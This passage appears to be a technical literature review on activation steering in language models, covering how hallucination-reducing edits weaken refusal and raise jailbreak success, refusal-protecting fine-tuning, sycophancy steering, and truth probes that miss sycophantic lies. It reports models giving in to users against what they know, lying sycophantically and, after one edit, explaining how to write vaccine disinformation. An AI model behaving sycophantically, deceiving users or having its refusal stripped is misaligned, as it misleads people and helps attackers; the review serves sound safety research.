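The choice of score can hide this. Suppose a model gets 100 sensitive questions, answers 40 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 40. One intervention makes it answer everything, and 30 of the 40 new answers are correct. Another makes it decline the 20 questions it used to get wrong.

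| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share correct | Share not false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Declines when wrong | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 100% |

*Inference-Time Intervention* measures truthfulness by the share of answers that are not false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The model that answers everything has become less truthful by this measure, even though it has become much more truthful by the share of answers that are correct.

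This may explain why Son and colleagues, who taught models to decline, found the opposite effect. According to *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, training that rewards models for expressing uncertainty or refusing often makes them less helpful. Mahmoud and colleagues instead value answers that the model would otherwise withhold. They don't name the TruthfulQA metric they used. If it counts a declined question as a failure, some of the gain could come directly from the loss of refusal. Counting how often the model declined TruthfulQA questions at each dose would show whether it did.

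The definitions can't explain the whole result, though. Many AdvBench requests ask for malware or similar help, and a model can refuse all of these without saying anything false, so the definitions don't require the attack success rate to reach 74.8%. In one printed example, the model explains after the TruthX edit how to write an article that falsely claims a vaccine has deadly side effects. The edit evidently improved the model's answers to TruthfulQA without making it avoid falsehood in general.

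The attack success rate can count harmless answers as successful attacks. Mahmoud and colleagues' examples of successful attacks include a request for a tutorial on starting a fire that spreads "quickly and safely". The model steered with ITI replies with ordinary advice on building a campfire. This answer shows that the model refuses less, but it would not help an attacker.

Reducing hallucination does not always weaken refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues took their question from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose paper *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* tested two methods for reducing hallucination in two models that read both images and text. The methods change how the models distribute attention over their input, and both made the models harder to attack. In MiniGPT-4, for example, one of them lowered an attack's success rate from 74.8% to 25.2%. Defences against attacks also made the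 models' answers about images more accurate.

Jin and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument that hallucination and jailbreaking follow similar optimisation paths. The argument assumes that the model puts nearly all its attention on one token and nearly all its probability on one output. It applies whether or not that output is harmful, so it explains little about safety in particular. The two methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions hidden in images, which would stop an attack without strengthening refusal. Even so, the results make it hard to claim that reducing hallucination always reduces refusal.

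Arditi and colleagues found that ablating refusal lowered TruthfulQA scores. This is further evidence against a simple trade-off between truthfulness and refusal, under which the scores should have risen.

### Whether hallucination is one thing

Using a single direction also assumes that false answers have something in common inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that many false answers look like correct ones internally. They asked Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual questions, and it answered 3,506 correctly. They then blocked attention to each question's subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For 1,406 of the wrong answers, the model had relied heavily on its associations with the subject. For instance, it might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it associates him with that city. For the other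 7,381, it had mostly guessed.

Existing detectors distinguished the guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is right. After the model was trained to decline, it did so for 82% of the guesses and 33% of the association errors.

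Models probably get many TruthfulQA questions wrong because of strong associations. If so, Mahmoud and colleagues trained their direction on the kind of error that is hardest to distinguish from the truth. The direction may have picked up other features of the wrong answers, such as their tone or how directly they respond to the question, and these could also affect refusal.

### Attention heads shared with refusal

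Mahmoud and colleagues explain the trade-off by attention heads that support both hallucination and refusal. To find them, they switched off one head at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed:

influence on an answer = ln P(answer) − ln P(answer with the head off)

C = influence on the wrong answer − influence on the right answer

A head with a positive C supports the wrong answer. Suppose switching off a head lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.7. The influences are 0.69 and −0.56, so C is 1.25 and the head counts as a hallucination head.

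The researchers identified refusal heads in the same way, by comparing a refusal with a harmful answer. They found a "notable overlap" between these and the hallucination heads. Steering towards truthfulness reduced the influence of the hallucination heads and also the activity of the refusal heads. When the researchers replaced the activations of the top 20 shared heads and increased the relative contribution of heads not involved in refusal, the attack success rate rose sharply.

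They don't say how large the overlap is compared with chance. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so two unrelated lists of 143 heads would share about

143 × 143 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 20

If the researchers counted every head with a positive C, the lists could be several times longer, and hundreds of heads could be on both by chance.

The method used to score the heads could also have created some of the overlap. In both tests, the model chose between two options by replying A or B. Any head that helps the model read the options or produce a letter could matter in both tests, even if it has no role in hallucination or refusal when the model writes freely. The refusal test used 157 StrongReject prompts that had already jailbroken the steered model, so that model's refusal heads were almost bound to look weaker on them.

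The knockout experiment also does not show that the two behaviours share a mechanism. The 20 heads were on the list of refusal heads, so we would expect removing them to weaken refusal whether or not they also support hallucination. A better experiment would compare this removal with removing 20 refusal heads that are *not* on the hallucination list, and with removing 20 random heads. It would also test whether removing the shared heads makes the model more truthful. Mahmoud and colleagues report neither the comparisons nor the truthfulness test. They also strengthened other heads at the same time, so part of the effect may not come from the removal.

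In a related study with stricter controls, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers an unanswerable question or responds that it doesn't know. They searched for these parts jointly instead of one at a time, removed them in order of importance, and compared the effect with that of 20 random removals. About a quarter of the parts they found were MLPs, which a search limited to attention heads would miss. The same design would work for harmful requests, which they did not study.

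Even if it were well established that the same heads carry both refusal and hallucination signals, the directions of those signals might not overlap. The output of one head in Llama-3-8B has 128 dimensions, so the two signals could easily be at right angles, and switching off the whole head would still remove both. Mahmoud and colleagues rely on the signals being separable within the shared heads, because their remedy only works if they are.

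### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

The remedy is meant for a different situation from the steering experiments, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on harmless data to improve it at some task and the model becomes less safe. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this training improves accuracy by weakening the hallucination heads, which also weakens refusal because refusal depends on the same heads.

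To prevent this, the researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the attention heads. They identify the features that contribute most to refusals of about 200 harmful requests and those that contribute most to wrong answers on 500 commonsense questions. They then drop the features that appear on both lists. The remaining refusal features span what they call the refusal subspace. They use QR decomposition to compute an orthonormal basis, q₁ to q_k, for this subspace.

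Fine-tuning works by computing a gradient g, which says how to change the weights to reduce the error on the training data. At every step, the method removes the part of the gradient that lies in the refusal subspace:

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Π(g) = (g·q₁) q₁ + … + (g·q_k) q_k

This is directional ablation applied to the training step instead of the activations. For example, with a single direction q = (1, 1)/√2 and a gradient g = (3, 1), the projection Π(g) is (2, 2), so training uses g − Π(g) = (1, −1).

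The protection isn't exact, because the researchers train with AdamW, a common method that rescales each entry of the gradient separately. If AdamW halved the first entry in the example, the step would become (0.5, −1), which again has a component along q. The researchers also train the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to. Changing these weights can change how much refusal signal the head passes on, even if no update points along a refusal direction.

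Still, the method worked well in tests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions, then measured its average accuracy on seven tasks and the success rates of attacks against it.

| | Average accuracy | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 0.77% | 0.32% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.23% | 9.90% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.88% | 0.96% |
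| LoRA, random features protected | – | 3.08% | 0.64% |
| LoRA, refusal features protected | 75.1% | 0.58% | 0.00% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method reduced the AdvBench rate from 9.23% to 0.58%, or from 48 answered requests to 3. It improved average accuracy by about 6 points, not the roughly 19 that Mahmoud and colleagues report. They print an average of 56.15% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the seven scores in that row average 68.7%, as in the table above. They make a similar error for Qwen2.5-7B, where the printed average of 61.26% should be 70.0%.

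Ordinary fine-tuning is also a weak baseline. It reached only 59% on the commonsense questions it was trained on, while LoRA reached 81%. Since the method uses LoRA, plain LoRA is the fairer comparison. Compared with plain LoRA, protecting the refusal features cut the AdvBench answers from 15 to 3 and lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points.

Unlike the steering experiments, this one has a good control, in which the researchers protected 100 random features in each layer. This left the AdvBench rate at about the level of plain LoRA, so the choice of features matters. The difference was larger when the researchers made a tenth of the training data harmful. Plain LoRA then gave an AdvBench rate of 55%, protecting random features gave 40%, and protecting the refusal features gave 4%. Restricting training in any way seems to help somewhat against harmful data, but most of the benefit came from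 protecting the refusal features.

The protected model also scored slightly higher than the original on TruthfulQA's usual multiple-choice measure (36.5% against 34.8%). This is encouraging for separate training, because the model kept refusing harmful requests while its accuracy improved. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not combine the protection with ITI, TruthX or their hallucination direction, so it is unknown whether the protection would prevent the damage those methods cause. They also don't report testing for false refusals. A model that refused many more harmless requests would get equally good attack success rates, and by their definition it would be less truthful.

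## Whether sycophancy can be separated from honest agreement

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user it knows is wrong, but it may use the same words as when it honestly agrees with a user who is right. If one agreement signal produces both, a developer who steers against sycophancy will also make the model contradict users who are right. Vennemeyer and colleagues make the strongest case that the two can be separated, but several later studies complicate it.

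### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish three behaviours, which they illustrate with the problem 18 − 12:

- **Sycophantic agreement**: the user says the answer is 5, and the model says 5 too, although it knows that the answer is 6.
- **Genuine agreement**: the user says 6, and the model says 6.
- **Sycophantic praise**: the model flatters the user, for instance with "You are brilliant", whatever answer it then gives.

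A model that outputs 5 because it can't subtract isn't being sycophantic. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model answered reliably when no user made a claim. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer, and the model had to give it in at least 40 of 50 attempts.

The questions were arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements, such as which country a city is in. Templates combined each question with a true or false claim from the user and a reply that agreed or disagreed, with or without praise. Some replies contained decoys such as "You are not exceptional", so that a direction for praise could not simply track remarks about the user. For each behaviour, the researchers computed the difference in mean activation, measured at the end of the reply, between replies that showed the behaviour and all the others.

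In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers. The cosine began to fall around layer 10, reached about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier mistook 42% of the sycophantic agreement for genuine agreement in the early layers, but only 7% in the late layers.

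### What the right angle means

A cosine near zero suggests that the two kinds of agreement have little in common, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that the activations vary along two perpendicular axes. One records whether the reply agrees with the user, with values A and −A, and the other records whether the reply is true, with values T and −T. If the four combinations are equally common, the differences in means are proportional to

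sycophantic agreement: (A, −T)

genuine agreement: (A, T)

and their cosine is

cos = (A² − T²) ÷ (A² + T²)

In early layers the model may not yet have computed whether the reply is true, so T is small and the cosine is near 1. The cosine falls to zero when T equals A, even though both directions still contain the same agreement axis. A cosine of 0.07 requires only that T be about 93% of A.

This model also predicts selective steering, even though it has no separate component for sycophancy. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement pushes the language model towards agreeing and towards saying something false. Both pushes favour repeating the user's claim if it is false, but they work against each other if it is true, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

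The difference between the two accounts could matter even to a developer who only wants selective steering, because they predict different side effects. If part of the vector pushes the model towards falsehood in general, adding the vector should also produce more false answers when the user makes no claim. Vennemeyer and colleagues report only the three behaviours, so their results don't settle which account is right.

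### Steering one behaviour at a time

The table shows how many percentage points steering moved each behaviour, averaged over the layers where the researchers tried it. The figure in brackets is the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours, averaged the same way.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement raised | Genuine agreement lowered | Praise raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
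| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The averages include layers where steering did very little. Vennemeyer and colleagues call a layer selective if steering moves the target behaviour by at least 3 points and at least three times as far as anything else, with side effects below 1 point counted as 1 point. Depending on the model and behaviour, 11% to 63% of layers qualified. Steering also stayed selective when the researchers first removed the directions for the other two behaviours.

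However, the controlled test can't show whether lowering sycophantic agreement, which is what a developer would want to do, leaves honest agreement intact. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim, so the researchers could only raise sycophantic agreement. The praise measure is also narrow. The model had to complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier scored the result.

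A harder test, on TruthfulQA questions without the knowledge filter, did measure the effect of subtracting the sycophantic vector. Subtraction lowered sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a false claim) from 49.8% to 45.3% of Qwen3-30B's answers, and genuine agreement (agreeing with a true claim) from 6.2% to 6.0%. These are relative drops of about 9% and 3%, though the second is only about five of the 2,451 answers. The direction of the result is encouraging, but most of the sycophancy remained, and a vector that removed more of it might also do more harm.

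The researchers also tested steering towards sycophancy on SYCON-Bench, where a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. This time they made the vectors from the benchmark's own conversations. The sycophantic vector made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by 0.14 with the first vector and 0.10 with the second, so the two were hard to tell apart on this measure.

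### Testing both sides of a question

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that steering against sycophancy also reduced honest agreement. The test presents a model with both sides of a topic in separate conversations. For example, the user says in one that cats are better pets than dogs, and in the other that dogs are better. A model that agrees both times is probably going along with the user. On factual topics, such as whether the Earth is flat or round, one side is correct, so the test can measure whether steering reduces agreement with the truth.

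Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B to answer as a friend in a casual conversation, beginning with yes or no. On seven of the 25 topics, the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, which was the criterion for sycophancy. Buchan computed the average activation before replies that disagreed, subtracted the average before replies that agreed, and added the difference to the model's activations at layer 8.

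On the sycophantic topics, agreement fell by 89% from a starting level of 93%. On the six topics with a clear scientific answer, agreement with the correct side fell by 20%, from about 89% to 71%. The steered model was less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. An evaluation that offered only the false side would not have detected this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all the false claims.

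How the vector was built probably explains much of the damage. The vector contrasts agreement with disagreement in general, rather than sycophantic agreement with honest agreement. On the factual topics, the model almost never agreed unless the user was right, so the contrast also includes the difference between true and false claims. Adding the vector may therefore cause later layers to process a true claim more like a false one.

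Buchan argues that the vector can't be a uniform push towards disagreement, because it affected opinions far more than facts even when the starting levels matched. The comparison uses factual statements with an average starting level of 95.7%, and agreement with them fell by only 14%. (That average fits five of the six topics, without the one about dinosaurs and humans.) But equal rates of agreement can hide very different degrees of confidence. Suppose the probability of a yes depends on a score m:

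P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m))

The model says yes to an opinion with m = 3 95% of the time and to a fact with m = 6 99.8% of the time. These rates are hard to distinguish with only 20 answers per statement. If steering lowers m by 5 for both, agreement drops to 12% for the opinion but only to 73% for the fact. In Buchan's sweep over steering strengths, agreement at the main strength was 9% for opinions and 72% for facts. An equal drop in m could therefore produce the whole pattern. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before and after steering would test this.

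Buchan also reports that the two kinds of agreement occupy different regions of activation space, but that the steering vector overlaps about equally with both. Buchan concludes that the model represents the distinction but steering with the vector can't make use of it. However, the sycophantic examples were mostly about topics like pets, seasons and drinks, and the factual ones about topics like vaccines and the Moon landing, so the difference in topic alone might explain why the regions differ.

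Steering reduced agreement with true claims more when the prompt didn't tell the model to act as a friend. Without that instruction, the model agreed with only 5% of the statements on three of the sycophantic topics, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Steering at half the main strength still lowered agreement with three true claims from 100% to 70%. With the friendly prompt, the same steering lowered it only to 97%. Each figure is based on about 30 answers, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a developer who leaves such a vector on all the time could do the most damage in conversations where there is little sycophancy to correct.

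Buchan suggests "refusal leakage" as another possible cause of the loss of honest agreement. The vector might overlap with the refusal direction and partly activate refusal. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that steering towards sycophancy tends to weaken refusal, since steering away from sycophancy should then strengthen it. But Buchan did not measure the overlap or ablate the refusal direction. The scoring also counts somewhat against the idea, because it excludes replies that neither agree nor disagree, which would include many refusals. The fall in honest agreement must therefore come mainly from replies that disagreed with true claims.

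### Steering attention heads instead

Steering at a different place in the model may avoid the damage. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that first answer correctly and then change to a wrong answer when the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" A probe on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B identified such cases with up to 99.6% accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction did not reduce them. Steering a small set of attention heads worked better. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma. The Gemma change may be noise. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, in which case abandoned answers fell only from 35 to 31.

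The equivalent of honest agreement here is correcting a wrong answer when the user rightly doubts it. Genadi and colleagues don't report these corrections under steering, but we can calculate them from the paper's figures. Without steering, Llama's second answers were correct on 37.2% of questions. It had kept a correct first answer on 25.0%, so it corrected a wrong one on 12.2%. With steering, the same calculation gives 49.3% − 38.4% = 10.9%. The steered model therefore gave up far fewer correct answers and corrected almost as many wrong ones. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can reduce sycophancy without making a model stubborn, though it comes from one small model.

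Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction like the one used in Inference-Time Intervention. The average cosine similarity between the two across Gemma's heads was −0.22. Steering towards truthfulness improved both the first and second answers, but the model still gave in to users about as often. So giving in is not just a general tendency towards falsehood, at least in these heads.

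### A direction that disappeared under cross-validation

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model is about to give in. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged each answer in four ways: plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal and the claim that everyone else disagreed. They recorded the activations just before the second reply. After a correct first answer, the models changed to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time.

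In a pilot with 52 Qwen conversations, the difference-in-means direction had an AUROC of 0.81 when the researchers scored it on the same conversations they had used to compute it. The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance, when they held out all the conversations about one question, computed the direction from the rest and scored the held-out ones.

Such overfitting is easy to reproduce. Suppose the activations contain no information about giving in and vary equally along k directions. With n₁ examples in one group and n₂ in the other, a difference in means scored on its own examples gets an AUROC of about

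Φ(√(k (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ÷ 2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. With 26 examples in each group and k = 17, this gives 0.79. With 143 and 212 examples, it gives 0.62. Aamir and Bin Adil observed these same two values at their selected Qwen layer when they went from the pilot to the full sample. An apparent signal of this size thus needs only chance variation along 17 directions, and Qwen's activations have 1,536 dimensions.

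On the full sample, the best AUROC on held-out questions was 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama, both below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. They also repeated the analysis 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question to set thresholds for a better-than-chance result. Qwen barely passed its threshold of 0.574, and Llama fell short of its threshold of 0.581. To check that the method could find a real direction, they used it to distinguish prompts with a challenge from prompts without one, and it scored 1.000 in both models. This control is much easier than the main task because the two kinds of prompt have different text.

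The result rules out a strong signal of this kind at this point in these two models. Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that a direction could still exist in larger models or in the attention heads. They never tried steering, because they had planned to test interventions only if the direction passed the 0.70 threshold, and it did not.

### Sceptical roles

Steering with a vector that has little overlap with the usual sycophancy direction can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used existing vectors for three roles: Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. Each vector is the average difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual self. The vectors were built without examples of sycophancy, though the researchers used such examples to choose the steering strength.

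They compared the role vectors with a targeted vector, made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, on philosophical questions where the user first states an opinion. On average, the role vectors had 68% of the targeted vector's effect on the log-odds of the sycophantic answer in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. But the role vectors did relatively better in Gemma when the measure was how often the model would choose the sycophantic answer. The role vectors lowered that share by an average of 9.2 percentage points in Gemma, against 8.9 for the targeted vector, and by 13.0 points in Qwen, against 20.9.

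Every role vector had a cosine similarity with the targeted vector below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, the cosines for the three sceptical roles were zero or slightly positive, so any overlap was in the direction of sycophancy, yet adding these vectors reduced it. There must therefore be more than one way to reduce sycophancy at the steered layer, although these may converge later in the network, as the circuits for different refusal vectors did.

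Part of the effect in Qwen may have nothing to do with roles. Ten random vectors of the same strength lowered the log-odds by 0.76 on average, with large differences between vectors, while the three roles lowered it by 1.70 to 2.27. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect. A role's name also doesn't reliably indicate whether steering towards it will reduce sycophancy. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to steer away from these roles to get the same result.

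To check for excessive disagreement, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims. Qwen stated the correct fact in all 16 cases without steering and with the Skeptic, Judge or targeted vector. With the Devil's Advocate vector, three cases were unclear. The perfect scores are only weak evidence that steering preserved honest agreement, because zero failures on eight true claims is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 30%. The grading also checked for the correct fact, not for agreement, so a reply could pass even if it began by needlessly disagreeing with the user.

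### Sycophancy among other misleading cues

A user's opinion is one of many cues that can lead a model away from a correct answer it would otherwise give. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such cues in five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the sycophantic case, the user suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Other cues include an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier turn in which the model chose the wrong option.

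For each cue, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activation when the model resisted from the average when it gave in. They tested each direction on a held-out dataset. When the cue was the user's suggestion, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.88, so the direction predicted sycophancy just before the model answered.

Whether sycophancy shared this direction with other biases depended on the model. In Qwen, the directions for the user's suggestion, the irrelevant fact and two kinds of misleading example had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 with one another. In Llama, only one of the six pairs exceeded 0.10. The cosine similarity between the directions for the user's suggestion and the fake earlier answer ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma, even though both present the model with an answer to stick to.

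Even so, steering against one bias often reduced another. In Llama, steering with a bias's own direction restored the correct answer in 29.2% of cases, compared with 21.9% for a different bias's direction and 0.8% for a random direction. The figures for Qwen were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. Directions for other biases were about three quarters as effective in both models, although the cosine similarities between directions were much lower in Llama. This interference is helpful because steering against one bias gives some protection against the others.

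Steering corrected 7% to 20% of the errors at strengths that preserved at least 90% of the correct answers the models had given despite the cue. Without the cue, the steered models still answered 94% to 98% of the questions correctly. But Gupta and colleagues excluded every case in which the cue pointed to the right answer, so these tests don't measure the effect on honest agreement, and a vector that made the model distrust all suggestions would have passed them.

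Most of this susceptibility appears after pretraining. Four of the five base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, gave in at most 4% as often as the finished models. In OLMo-2, whose developers released intermediate versions, the share of known answers that the model abandoned in response to a cue rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during the first stage of chat training, in which the model learns from example responses.

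### Why the studies disagree

The choice of contrast probably matters most. Vennemeyer and colleagues compare sycophantic agreement with replies that include genuine agreement, so whatever the two have in common partly cancels out. Buchan puts both kinds of agreement on the same side of the subtraction. In the two-axis model above, Vennemeyer and colleagues' vector combines agreement with falsehood, while Buchan's mainly contains agreement, so we would expect Buchan's to affect honest agreement more even if both came from the same language model.

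The results also depend heavily on when the measurement is taken. A finished reply already shows whether the model gave in. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this by training a simple classifier on the words of such replies. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 without seeing any activations, only 0.01 to 0.08 below their probes. High probe scores at the end of a reply may therefore reflect phrases such as "You're right" and be weak evidence of how the model decided to use them. Aamir and Bin Adil measured before the reply and found almost nothing.

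Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues also measured before the answer and found a signal. Their models were several times larger, and they had more examples. Their models also had to answer with a single letter, so the decision had to be nearly complete when they took the measurement. In a free-form reply to a challenge, the model might settle on its answer only after the first few words. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, they don't show whether the direction appears only in larger models.

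The knowledge filter can make separation look easier than it is, because it selects facts about which the model is very confident. The calculation with yes and no showed that a general push against agreement would hardly change such answers. Developers should therefore also test true claims about which the model is only fairly sure, since users often ask a model to confirm something that neither of them is certain about.

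Sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions may be distinct in some models but not in others. Baez and colleagues challenged models after they had either corrected a false claim or taken a neutral position on an opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for giving in on facts and on opinions had a cosine of 0.84, and each changed both behaviours about equally. In Llama-3.1-8B the cosine was −0.11, and the opinion vector changed sycophancy about opinions by 59 points, compared with 19 for the factual vector. Using two vectors with separate strengths lowered Llama's rate of giving in on opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector. On facts the rates were 9% and 11%.

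Buchan's sycophantic topics were nearly all opinions, while Vennemeyer and colleagues used only facts in their controlled test, so their results may concern different directions. A direct comparison would use each vector separately to steer the same model against sycophancy, until both had reduced it by the same amount, and then count how often the model still agreed with true claims.

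## Honesty and sycophancy: why truth probes miss sycophantic lies

A model that knows the right answer and agrees with a wrong one is arguably lying. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements hardly detected such sycophantic lies in Llama-3.3-70B. Early steering research gave a little support to the idea that steering against sycophancy would make a model more honest in general. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) found that vectors made from sycophancy data also changed TruthfulQA scores, though only weakly.

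### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

An answer is accurate if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the model would say without pressure. Ying and colleagues began with five datasets in which the accurate answer is also the honest one. The datasets cover definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction (such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*) and ethics. In the first four, a user asks for a fact and the reply is a true or false statement. In the ethics set, the reply says whether an action is wrong.

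The sycophantic-lying set judges honesty by the model's own earlier answer, not by the correct one. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions from MMLU, first without context and then with a short biography of an expert user who prefers one of the options. If the user prefers a different option and the model switches to it, the new answer counts as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert prefers the model's original option, and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

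The expectation-inverted set separates truth from what the user asked for. The user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply is again a true or false statement. Ying and colleagues use the word "lie" oddly here, applying it to the *true* statement because it goes against the request. With these labels, a probe that detects literal falsehood should score far below 0.5, and a probe that detects departures from the user's request should score far above it.

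### What the probes detected

The researchers trained a probe on each dataset with logistic regression, a standard method that finds the weights that best separate two groups of examples. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

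*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) reports similar trouble in smaller models. Its score, which uses a truth probe on sparse autoencoder features, identified sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.73 in Gemma-2-2B, but only 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B.

The probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. It may still have picked up something about truth, since reversing its scores would give 0.72. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such reversals can arise. In the paper's game, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally but reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either.

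In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, as it would if it tracked the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, a truth probe can fail completely even when the truth is easy to read from the same activations.

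Mixed training also worked for Ying and colleagues, whose single probe trained on all their datasets did about as well on each one as the probe trained on that dataset alone. They conclude that truth directions form a spectrum, from those that work in every domain to those that work in only one.

The combined probe had already seen sycophantic lies in training, so this result is not evidence that a broadly trained probe will detect kinds of lies it wasn't trained on. Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as varied as possible, but warn that the resulting probe may still miss new kinds of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) takes this approach much further, training lie detectors on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data.

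Some of the sycophantic answers may also not have been lies. The model switched its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident. If a physics professor says that the answer is D, a model that was leaning towards A might reasonably change its mind, and a truth probe should then not flag D as false. To limit this, Ying and colleagues kept only examples where the model's confidence was above 50%. They also tried keeping only those where its original answer was correct, and got similar results. This makes persuasion a less likely explanation, but a model that is 60% confident can still be persuaded. They don't report how well the truth probes separate right from wrong answers to the same questions when no user states a preference. If the probes fail there too, the cause is the difficulty or format of the questions rather than sycophancy.

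### Measuring overlap where the data vary

The ordinary cosine doesn't explain which probes transfer. It was near zero for most pairs, including the probes for definitions and empirical facts, although the definitions probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(a, b) = (a·Σb) ÷ √((a·Σa) × (b·Σb))

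Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the test data, a table of how much each activation dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, which vary independently, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Take the probes a = (1, 2) and b = (2, −1). Their ordinary cosine is zero, because 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The weighted cosine is

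(100 × 2 − 1 × 2) ÷ √(104 × 401) = 198 ÷ 204.2 = 0.97

The probes are at right angles, yet they rank the activations almost identically because they differ only along a dimension in which the activations hardly vary. Ordinary cosine can also overstate how similar two probes are. The probes (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their weighted cosine is zero.

Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations in their data effectively vary in fewer than 100. Most dimensions therefore affect the ordinary cosine but have little effect on any probe's scores. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

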